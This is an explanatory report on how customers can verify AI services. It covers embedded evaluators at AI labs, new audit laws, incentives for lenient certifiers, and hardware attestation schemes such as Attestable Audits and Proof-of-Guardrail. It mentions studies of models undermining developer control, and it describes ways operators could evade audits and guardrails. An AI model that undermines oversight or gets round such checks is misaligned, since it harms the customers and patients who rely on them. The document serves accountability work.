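The two companies and the evaluators then had to agree on what the evaluators could publish. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which carries reporting by Reuters, cites two unnamed people who said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5. Anthropic replied that this wasn't an accurate description of all its discussions. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

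Anthropic published the terms of METR's access later in October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise publicly without revealing the redacted text. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

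METR can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or details of how Anthropic designs its models, so customers can't assume that it has checked how Anthropic handles their conversations. Most other evaluators get less access. Those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Transluce will review the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study the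 internals of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

The blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. The terms for interviews are stricter. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a weekend, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

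Critics say this falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Even Apollo has to involve OpenAI before it can have a substantive conversation with anyone who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that METR had asked in October for access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed.

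The choice of topics may matter more to a customer than the missing Slack messages. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The projects may still reveal a lot about how OpenAI's models behave.

### The dismissed researchers

Interviews are useful only if staff feel free to talk. In October 2026, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, published a letter warning that their dismissals were discouraging former colleagues from speaking openly.

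Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that he believed he was really dismissed for warning about losing the ability to monitor agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

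OpenAI gave a different account in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns and remained committed to outside assessors. But it didn't say publicly what the three had done.

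Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. Either way, OpenAI employees now know that three colleagues lost their jobs after working with outside safety groups or speaking up about safety, and they may be more careful about what they tell an auditor. An auditor should try to check what employees say against records, and shouldn't treat an interview in which an employee raises no concerns as strong evidence that there are none.

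### The European Commission's power to evaluate models

All the audits described so far needed the company's consent. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to use enforcement powers under the EU AI Act that don't depend on consent. They apply to providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

The Commission can demand documents and information from a provider. If these aren't enough to judge whether the provider is complying with the law, Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through its interface or other technical means, including the source code. A provider that refuses access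 risks a fine.

This solves one problem with voluntary audits, since the provider can't pick the evaluator or turn it away. But the Commission decides when to use the power, so a company that builds a product on a model can complain about the provider but can't force an evaluation. The power also covers the model but not everything a small operator adds to it. The Commission could examine the model underneath the hospital's agent without seeing the agent's system prompt or guardrail.

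### A smaller audit for the hospital

The hospital's operator is unlikely to get an audit like METR's. Even an AAL-1 audit could cost more than the hospital pays for the service in a year. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that few organisations can rigorously assess leading models, and those few will probably prioritise the largest developers.

But a small operator has less to inspect. One experienced engineer and one clinician might manage the following in four days, which would cost $16,000 at an illustrative $2,000 per person per day.

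1. Compare the live configuration with the contract. The engineer hashes the system prompt, guardrail rules and tool settings on the running service and checks them against the list that the operator supplied.
2. Test the parts separately. The clinician sends difficult messages to the agent with the guardrail on and then off, to see how much depends on it.
3. Trace real replies. The hospital picks 300 replies at random from its own records, and the engineer looks for each one in the operator's guardrail logs. If all 300 are there, the logs are missing fewer than 1% of replies, with 95% confidence.
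4. Check the bills. The model's developer charges the operator for each use. If the operator sent the hospital a million replies but paid the developer for only 800,000, something else may have written the rest.
5. Read the incident records and compare them with the complaints that patients made to the hospital.
6. Interview at least two members of staff privately, and ask them about the same recent change or incident.
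7. Write down everything that the operator refused to show, along with its reasons.

The third and fourth steps are especially useful because the operator doesn't control the hospital's records or the developer's bills, but neither step is conclusive. An operator could write a log entry without running the guardrail, and one with many customers could use their traffic to hide a gap in the bill. The auditor would then need the figures for all the operator's customers, which the operator may have good reasons to keep confidential.

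### What the auditor isn't shown

Even a good auditor sees only what the provider shows it during its visits. The provider could run the approved configuration on the server being inspected and a different one elsewhere. The auditor can make this harder by choosing the server and samples itself and giving little notice. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without an adequate reason. The hospital should put that rule in the contract so that the provider can't gain by withholding records.

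Evaluators who stay for months or years observe more of what happens, but the provider may still restrict what they see, as both Anthropic and OpenAI do. A yearly audit can miss what happens between visits. The harmful instruction that Anthropic added to Claude Code's system prompt in April 2026 lasted four days. A one-week audit at a random time of year would have about a 3% chance of overlapping with a change that short. An auditor who came later could find it only if the provider had logged the change and kept the log intact.

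## Certificates, and who checks the auditors

A four-day audit gives one hospital evidence about one operator. An operator with fifty customers can't host fifty auditors, and many of those customers couldn't afford one. A certificate lets them all rely on the same audit. An auditor compares the service, or the company behind it, with a written standard. A certifier reviews the findings and, if they meet the standard, issues a short statement saying so. Customers who never meet the auditor rely on that statement, so the certifier becomes their root of trust. The operator usually chooses and pays the certifier.

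### Reading a certificate

Suppose the operator sends the hospital a certificate headed "AI Safety Certified". The hospital should look for five details before giving it any weight.

| Detail | What makes it useful | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | A named certifier that an independent body has accredited, with a public register of its certificates | A logo that nobody outside the operator can confirm |
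| Standard | A public document with a version number and a pass mark | "Industry best practice" |
| Configuration covered | Hashes or dated versions of the model, system prompt, guardrail and tools | Only the name of the company or product |
| Date | When the tests took place and when the certificate expires | Only the date of issue |
| Change that voids it | A list of changes that end the certificate early | No mention of changes |

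A useful certificate might read: *Between March 1 and 19, 2027, we tested the configuration whose hash begins 7be1 against version 2 of the patient-messaging standard. With 95% confidence, fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its replies were harmful. This certificate expires on March 19, 2028, or as soon as the operator changes the model, system prompt or guardrail.* The hospital can compare the hash with the one in its contract. A match means only that the operator claims to be running the certified configuration.

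Certificates work well for things that stay the same, such as boilers, but an AI service may change within a month of passing inspection. Anthropic changed Claude Code's system prompt and reversed the change four days later. The change would have voided any certificate of the tool's behaviour, and a certifier could hardly have finished new tests before the reversal.

### Certifying a management system

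Many certificates that AI companies display don't cover a configuration. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, put someone in charge, keep records, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation states which apply to it and justifies leaving out the others.

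The certifier first reads the organisation's documents. It then interviews staff and samples records to see whether staff follow the procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check every year. Private certifiers, not ISO, issue the certificates, and national accreditation bodies assess the certifiers.

The standard doesn't set a maximum rate of harmful replies. The hospital's operator could know that its agent gives harmful advice once in every 1,000 replies and still hold a valid certificate, provided it had assessed this risk and accepted it under its own documented criteria. A certifier might well question those criteria, but it would have no numerical limit to enforce.

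However, a management certificate stays valid after changes that would void a certificate of behaviour. If the operator replaces its system prompt, last month's test results no longer apply, but its procedure for testing new prompts still applies. The hospital can treat an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as some evidence that the operator will retest after a change, but it still needs separate evidence of the harm rate. The hospital should also read the certificate's scope line, since the certificate might cover only a different product from the same company.

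### California's laws on auditors

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. Neither of them certifies an AI system.

The text of the first, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public registry. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of the controls or processes that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law, so a private test of the hospital's own three claims might fall outside it. The auditor must write a signed report that covers, among other things:

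- the scope of the audit, and the results with the documentation behind them;
- whether the company follows its own safety standards, where these are within the scope;
- anything in scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any material gaps in its access.

The last item is the one a customer needs most and the one most likely to be missing from a one-page certificate. The auditor gives the report to the company it audited, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. The hospital would have to ask the operator for the report, and could make providing it a condition of the contract.

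The law also bars auditors from assessing their own work or having interests that would be expected to impair their independence. People can't audit a company if, in the previous 12 months, they held a job there with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. An earlier draft also banned auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months afterwards. The signed law bans job-seeking only during the audit, so an auditor can seek a job there as soon as it ends. Licensed accountants count as meeting the independence rules if they follow their own profession's independence rules.

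The second law, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, requires a state agency to set criteria by January 1, 2028 for designating some auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs). IVOs are auditors that have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. No company has to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that met an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

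Under the bill's 2025 version, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person could show otherwise. That would have made a lenient certificate worth a lot of money to a developer. Another draft, analysed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), called for one set of standards for legal compliance and a stricter set for advanced safety. The signed law has neither feature. A state designation will be evidence that an auditor is competent, but the hospital will still have to find out what the auditor examined.

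Both laws prepare for audits that the state may demand later. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Governor Gavin Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise him in November 2026 on whether to require evaluators inside the companies that develop the most powerful systems and whether to define an adequate audit.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

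Illinois has passed a law requiring a few companies to be audited. It is the first US state to do so, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), applies to developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From January 1, 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year.

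Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on its findings. The auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. It then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's main section, describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish the report within 30 days, though it may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes and justifies the redactions.

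The main section requires each developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, so the audit checks the developer against its own framework. The law firm Akerman compares this to securities law, because Illinois requires disclosure and doesn't judge which models are good or bad. Compulsory audits will probably expose a developer that ignores a precise promise, but they will do much less about vague ones, such as xAI's statement that it "may" shut a system down.

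The hospital's operator is far too small to fall under SB 315. The developer of the underlying model may well be covered, and if so, the hospital can read the published report from 2028. The report will cover how the developer manages catastrophic risks, but it will contain very little about advice on fevers. The law defines catastrophic risks as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

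On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary national scheme called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes a commitment to internal controls and outside auditing. The accord isn't legally enforceable, so a company that dismissed its auditor or picked an undemanding one would risk embarrassment but no legal penalty.

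### Why certifiers compete on leniency

Under both the Illinois law and ISO/IEC 42001, the company being audited chooses its auditor. Scholl argues in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that this arrangement will fail for AI as it has in finance.

Scholl's main example is the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crash. Banks bundled loans together and paid an agency to rate each bundle. If an analyst thought a bundle didn't deserve the safest rating, the bank could take it to a more compliant agency. The government had certified these agencies, but a strict one would have lost business immediately, while penalties for false ratings came about a decade later and never threatened the firms' survival. His second example is accounting. The accountants of the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX were fined just $745,000. Enron's accountant, Arthur Andersen, did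 lose its customers, but governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left.

A simple model shows how the incentive works. Let $V$ be the value to the certifier of keeping a client that would leave if it failed, $q$ the chance that someone discovers an undeserved pass, and $F$ the certifier's loss if that happens. Leniency pays when

$$qF < V$$

Suppose the operator pays the certifier $50,000 a year and would otherwise stay for five years, so $V$ is $250,000. If the chance of discovery is 5%, the certifier's loss on being caught would have to exceed $5 million for honesty to be more profitable. At that chance of discovery, a fine of $745,000 is an expected loss of only about $37,000. Some certifiers will be honest anyway, but they will tend to lose clients to those that aren't.

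Customers could counteract this by preferring strict certifiers. Scholl doubts that they will, because buyers of AI don't bear all the harm it might cause. I expect this depends on the kind of harm, though the evidence is thin. A hospital suffers when its own patients get bad advice, so it has good reason to want a strict certifier. But a company using a model to write advertisements has little reason to pay more to prevent someone else from using that model to make a weapon.

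Governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, so some people propose licensing private verifiers. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to hire one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods. Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, favours a similar scheme that developers could choose to join in return for some protection from liability. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that independent verifiers could separate the facts about a system's safety from the political decision about what to do. In both schemes, a verifier whose clients miss the government's targets can lose its licence.

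Losing a licence would make $F$ very large, which is a reasonable answer to Scholl if the government notices failures in time. It might notice harms like the hospital's in time, since an agent ten times worse than certified would injure patients within months. But a lenient verifier could keep its licence for decades if the harm is a catastrophe that may happen only once or never.

### The Gujarat trial

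*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which offers much better evidence than analogies with finance. Gujarat required certain industrial plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their air and water pollution and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors.

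The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants over two years. About half of the plants, picked at random, continued as before. For the others, the researchers changed the auditors' incentives:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover proper measurements.
3. They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' readings.
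4. In the second year, they tied part of the auditors' pay to accuracy.

The researchers also had independent measurements taken at plants under the old system. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, but the independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' false readings were just below the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average (roughly a fifth of the typical variation between plants). Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the heaviest penalties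 from the regulator.

This is strong evidence that auditors respond to who chooses and pays them and to whether anyone checks their work. But the changes were introduced together, so we can't tell from the trial how much each one contributed. The higher fee may also have mattered, since an auditor who is paid too little to take a measurement is tempted to make it up.

### Choosing and paying AI auditors

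In the simple model, random assignment and central payment shrink $V$, because a client can no longer dismiss a strict auditor. Central payment would be fairly easy to copy for AI. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Leading AI companies would each contribute perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or $10 million to $50 million at the time. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, set eligibility rules and rotate assessors after a set period. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pool the money, and Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea.

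Random assignment is harder because it needs many interchangeable auditors. Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), expects few firms to qualify under the Illinois law at first, since financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and safety researchers may never have conducted a formal audit. Scholl adds that random assignment would remove the competition that is supposed to make licensed verifiers improve. A weighted lottery could be a compromise, giving more assignments to auditors whose work holds up better when re-checked.

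A company can withhold access as well as money. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they must be careful because they want companies "to let us back in". An auditor paid from a central pool would still have this worry if access depended on the company's goodwill. The Illinois law partly addresses this by giving the auditor a right to the necessary materials, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have signed a letter urging companies to admit several evaluation groups and give them full editorial control and the same access as the companies' own safety staff.

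### Re-checking an AI audit

Re-checks raise $q$, the chance of discovery. In Gujarat, an engineer could return to the same chimney with the same kind of instrument and compare the result with a legal limit. Some parts of an AI audit are nearly as easy to repeat. A second auditor can hash the same files, look for the same 300 replies in the guardrail logs, or grade the same answers again.

Suppose an auditor grades 30,000 of the hospital agent's replies and reports that none was harmful, after knowingly passing ten harmful ones. A second team grades a random fifth of the replies. If it recognises every harmful reply it sees, its chance of missing all ten is $0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$, so it has an 89% chance of exposing the false report. With $V$ still at $250,000, a loss of about $281,000 would then be enough to make honesty more profitable than lying, compared with $5 million before. If the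 auditor had hidden only three harmful replies, the chance of exposure would fall to 49%.

Judgments about safety are much harder to re-check. Two honest teams may disagree about whether a guardrail is adequate or a test was difficult enough. A lenient auditor can also choose easy questions and report the answers accurately, so re-grading those answers would find nothing wrong. A second auditor would have to write new questions, and if the result was worse, the first could reply that the new questions were unrealistic. Re-checks are therefore better at catching false records than at catching easy tests. A standard that fixes the sampling method and the definition of harm in advance would give auditors less room to be lenient.

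The new laws allow audits to be re-checked but don't require it. Under AB 1405, auditors must keep the evidence behind their results for ten years, but the California agency investigates after someone reports a violation and doesn't have to sample audits at random. In Illinois, a developer may forbid its auditor from copying or keeping materials, so a second team might have to return to the developer's offices to see the same evidence.

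Truthful reports reduced pollution in Gujarat only because the regulator could act on them. There was a legal limit, and the plants that exceeded it by the most had the most to fear from the regulator. Few AI systems face a comparable numerical limit, so customers have to write one into their contracts.

The hospital can act without waiting for a national fund. If it and nine other customers of the same operator split the cost of the $16,000 audit and pay a second team $3,200 to repeat a fifth of the work, each pays $1,920. They can draw the auditor by lot from a list they compiled themselves, and their contracts can require the operator to admit whoever is drawn. The operator then can't choose the auditor, doesn't pay it, and can't dismiss it for reporting bad news.

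## Hardware attestation: proving which program ran

An auditor who hashes the files on an operator's server learns what the server held that day, but the operator could load something else that evening. Hardware attestation lets the hospital repeat part of the auditor's check every time it connects to the service. The server's processor signs a statement of which program it loaded, using a key that the operator doesn't have. The program has to run in a trusted execution environment (TEE), the area of the processor that should keep the operator out.

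### One connection, step by step

Suppose the operator runs its agent in a TEE, and the hospital's gateway is about to send it a patient's message.

1. When the machine starts, the hardware hashes each piece of software and combines the hashes into a single value, the measurement.
2. The program in the TEE generates a pair of session keys. The private key never leaves the TEE's memory.
3. The gateway sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
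4. The chip signs a statement containing the measurement, the nonce and the public session key.
5. The gateway checks the signature, compares the measurement with an approved one, and confirms that the nonce is the one it just sent.
6. If everything matches, the gateway encrypts the patient's message with the public session key. Only the program in the TEE can decrypt it.

The measurement in step 1 is typically a chain of hashes:

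$$m_i = H(m_{i-1} \,\|\, c_i)$$

Here $c_i$ is the $i$-th component to load (for example, firmware, then the operating system, then the agent, then its settings), $H$ is a hash function, and $\|$ joins two strings. Each value is computed from the one before it, so changing any component or the loading order changes the final measurement.

The gateway checks the signature through a chain of certificates. Each chip signs with its own key, and a certificate from the manufacturer confirms that this key belongs to a genuine chip. The gateway therefore needs only the manufacturer's public key in advance.

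Without the nonce, the operator could run the approved program once, save the signed statement, and present it again later while running something else. If the statement left out the session key, the operator could use one machine running the approved program to answer the gateway's checks and send the patients' messages to another. The list of approved measurements also has to be up to date, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out. If the list still includes an old version with a known flaw, the operator can run that version and pass the check.

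*Remote Attestation*, the documentation for an encrypted service from the AI developer Cohere, describes two ways to divide this work. On servers with AMD processors, a small program on the customer's own network sends the nonce and checks the evidence. On servers with Intel processors, Intel checks the evidence and issues a signed pass, valid for a few minutes, which the customer's program checks. In both cases the evidence must also show that debugging is switched off, because a debugger could let the operator look inside the service.

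### Knowing what the measurement should be

A measurement is a string of characters, so the hospital has to know which program produces it. If the operator supplies the expected value, the hospital learns only that the operator is running a program the operator chose.

Ideally, someone the hospital trusts reads the program's source code, compiles it and hashes the result. This works only with a reproducible build, meaning that the same source code always produces exactly the same file. Each party can then compile the program and compare its file with the published one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) warns that letting one party control the build is enough to undermine the assurance, since that party could add a hidden function after everyone else has read the code. The build tools need checking too. The paper mentions a 2016 security talk about TEE software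 whose build tools were downloaded over an unprotected connection, so an attacker could have inserted malicious code.

The measurement may also leave out the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that the program in a TEE is often a general loader that can run many models. Two servers with identical measurements could then be running different weights. To support the hospital's identity claim, the loader must hash the weights and either include the hash in the signed statement or refuse to load weights whose hash is wrong.

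If outsiders can read the program, they can check whether it saves messages or sends out anything except the reply. If it does neither, that is much better evidence that the operator isn't collecting patient data than any number of test questions could give. But messages must be decrypted only inside the TEE. In a simpler arrangement, the host decrypts each request before forwarding it to the TEE, so the host can read everything.

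An operator could still publish harmless code for reviewers and approve a special version for one customer. A public log makes this harder to hide. The operator adds every approved measurement to a list, usually a Merkle tree, that anyone can read and nobody can edit without being detected. The customer's software refuses to connect to a program whose measurement isn't on the list. The operator can still approve a harmful version, but only where researchers and other customers can see it. Customers should also compare the log's root with one another, in case the operator shows them different lists.

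Cohere publishes signed lists of approved measurements. On AMD servers, the customer's program installs a new list only after confirming that Cohere's release process signed it and that it is recorded in Rekor, a public log. Apple uses a similar approach in Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone. The phone sends data only to servers whose software is in Apple's public log, and outside researchers can inspect that software. However, Apple designs the chips and runs the servers, so its customers still have to trust Apple's hardware.

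### Why the graphics chip needs its own attestation

Large language models run mostly on graphics chips, which are separate from the main processor. If the hospital checks only the main processor, the patient's message may leave the TEE as soon as the model starts working on it. The operator could then read the data on its way to the graphics chip, or use the chip's debugging features to copy its memory.

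NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes how the company extends the protection to its graphics chips. NVIDIA builds a private signing key into each chip at the factory. When the server starts, a verification service compares signed evidence from the graphics chip and the processor with known good values. The server receives secrets, such as the key that decrypts the model's weights, only after passing this check. A developer can therefore put a secret model on another company's machines without handing over a readable copy.

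Large models often need several graphics chips, so the data also has to stay encrypted when it moves between them. NVIDIA's B200 and B300 systems support this for up to eight chips. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the company offers this protection, called confidential computing, on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin chips.

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system that checks the graphics chip for the customer. A program in the TEE runs the check and starts the model only if the chip passes. The customer verifies the program by its measurement and relies on it to check the chip. This is convenient, but whoever reviews the program's code has to confirm that it stops when the check fails.

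### Attestable Audits

An auditor may want to test a model without showing the developer the questions, while the developer doesn't want to show the auditor the weights. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses a TEE to run the test without either side seeing the other's secrets, then ties the result to the model that customers use.

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on a test program and a set of questions.
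2. A TEE starts and publishes an attestation with a public key. After checking it, the developer uploads the encrypted model and the auditor uploads the encrypted test.
3. The TEE decrypts both and runs the test in a sealed-off area, so that neither side's code can tamper with the rest of the system. The test produces a single overall score.
4. The TEE signs a statement linking the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions to that score. The statement goes into a public log.
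5. To serve customers, the developer loads the model into another TEE. That TEE hashes the model and stops if the hash differs from the one in the log.
6. A customer sends an encrypted question and receives the answer with an attestation that links the model, question, answer and score.

Step 5 improves on an ordinary certificate because the TEE checks that the certified model is the one running. A customer can keep the attestation from step 6 and show it to a regulator if the answer turns out to be harmful despite a good score.

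The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a kind of TEE without a graphics chip. They used a small Llama model at 4-bit precision and ran 500 prompts for each of three tests, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic answers.

| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics chip, no TEE | 202 | $0.12 |
| Processor, no TEE | 2.04 | $2.61 |
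| Processor with TEE | 1.84 | $5.80 |

The TEE version cost about 48 times as much as the graphics chip version. The processor without a TEE cost 22 times as much, so adding the TEE roughly doubled the price, mainly because it needed a larger machine. At 1.84 tokens per second, a 200-token reply to a patient would take almost two minutes. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on suitable graphics chips to cost as little as five times the normal price, and the newer measurements below suggest it would now cost much less.

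The design includes an optional first step for models that are too big to test. A TEE shrinks the model by lowering its precision and signs a statement that the smaller version came from the original, though the smaller version may not perform as well. In the prototype, the 4-bit model answered 51.4% of the general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for a 16-bit version, but the two also had different limits on input length.

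A score also reflects only what the test measured, so a good score in general knowledge is weak evidence of good advice on fevers. The hospital should also have the auditor test the whole agent, because the prototype's attestation covers only the model, not the system prompt and tools that the operator adds.

The parties can rely less on any one chip maker by running the test on TEEs from several makers. Each party can then decide which result to believe. However, each TEE would hold a copy of the model and the questions, so a single broken TEE could expose them.

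### Proof-of-Guardrail

For its process claim, the hospital needs more than a record, signed by the operator, that the guardrail screened each reply. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes how to get the evidence from hardware instead.

An open-source guardrail runs inside a wrapper, a program that every message to or from the agent must pass through. The TEE measures the wrapper and then loads the operator's agent, whose system prompt stays secret. After the guardrail screens the agent's reply, the wrapper hashes the patient's message and the reply together. The chip then signs this hash along with the wrapper's measurement. The hospital can compute the expected measurement from the public code, hash the messages itself, and check that both results match what the chip signed.

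The hash of each reply is essential because, as *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) points out, an ordinary attestation shows which software a device has installed but not what the device then computes. The wrapper's code is public, so the hospital can see that the wrapper requests a signature only after the guardrail has run.

Jin and colleagues tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Nitro Enclaves. They simulated an operator who changed a line of the guardrail's code, altered the attestation or edited the reply afterwards, and the checks caught all 210 attempts. Running in the TEE increased the waiting time by 34% on average, and by 25% to 38% for individual steps. Producing an attestation took about 98 milliseconds and checking it took 5.

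The machine cost $0.192 an hour, about 18 times as much as the smallest ordinary machine that could run the agent ($0.0104). The TEE needed a larger machine because it keeps all its software in memory. The difference is only about $130 a month, which a hospital group with a million messages a month could easily pay, though it might need several such machines.

The guardrail in these tests, Llama Guard 3, is a model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. It caught only 54% of the unsafe cases in a set of chat messages, and 41% of the messages it flagged were harmless. Suppose the hospital's agent drafts 1,000 harmful replies a month and its guardrail also catches 54%. The other 460 reach patients, each with a valid proof that the guardrail screened it. The operator has kept its process claim, but 460 harmful replies exceed the hospital's limit of 100 a month. The hospital still has to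 grade a sample of the replies to find out whether they are safe.

The proof also didn't cover Llama Guard itself, which ran outside the TEE. The wrapper sent each message to a copy of the model through the reseller OpenRouter and acted on the verdict that came back. The attestation shows that the wrapper requested a verdict, but the hospital would have to trust OpenRouter and its hosts to have used the right model. An operator could avoid this problem by running the guardrail on an attested graphics chip.

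Because the guardrail's code is public, a malicious operator can also search in private for harmful wording that gets past it. A badly written wrapper might let the agent run its own commands inside the TEE and switch the guardrail off. Jin and colleagues suggest restricting the operator's secret part to text instructions that can't run as code, and accepting proofs only for guardrails that experts consider good.

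In the researchers' demonstration on Telegram, users requested a proof when they wanted one. The hospital's contract would require the gateway to request one for every reply.

### When a valid attestation isn't enough

Attestation establishes the hospital's claim only if all of these conditions hold:

- The chip really does isolate the program, and it measures the software correctly.
- The manufacturer's signing keys stay secret. Anyone who had one could sign a statement about a program that never ran.
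- The measured program has no flaw that lets the operator in, and the hospital's own checking software works.
- All the traffic that matters goes through the TEE.
- The operator agrees to set all this up.

Ristea and Mavroudis add that attestation doesn't protect against a provider that controls the whole attestation system. If one company makes the chips, signs the statements and runs the service, customers still have to trust that company.

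These conditions fail in practice. *Is private inference real yet?*, an independent public registry, checks several services with attestation every day. In May 2026 it found that models hosted by Phala and sold through the reseller RedPill ran on a development version of the operating system. A startup script installed the operator's login key. The measurement included the script, so the attestation was accurate, but only someone who read the script would have known that the operator could log in to the machine.

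The registry also found gaps between parts of a service. NEAR AI's gateway confirmed that the machines behind it were genuine, up-to-date Intel TEEs, but it didn't restrict which programs they ran. Customers could close this gap with software that accepted only specific programs. On May 5, such software detected that the service had answered a request for a DeepSeek model with a Qwen model. The Qwen model could have been a routine replacement for a retired model, but nobody had told the customer.

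The checking tools can also be faulty. One from Phala read the signed passes from NVIDIA and Intel without verifying their signatures, so it would have accepted a forged pass. The registry relied on the same tool and listed this among its limitations. Only one of the registry's 22 entries passed every automated check that applied to it, although several failed only because the service didn't respond or no longer offered the model.

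### When the operator owns the machine

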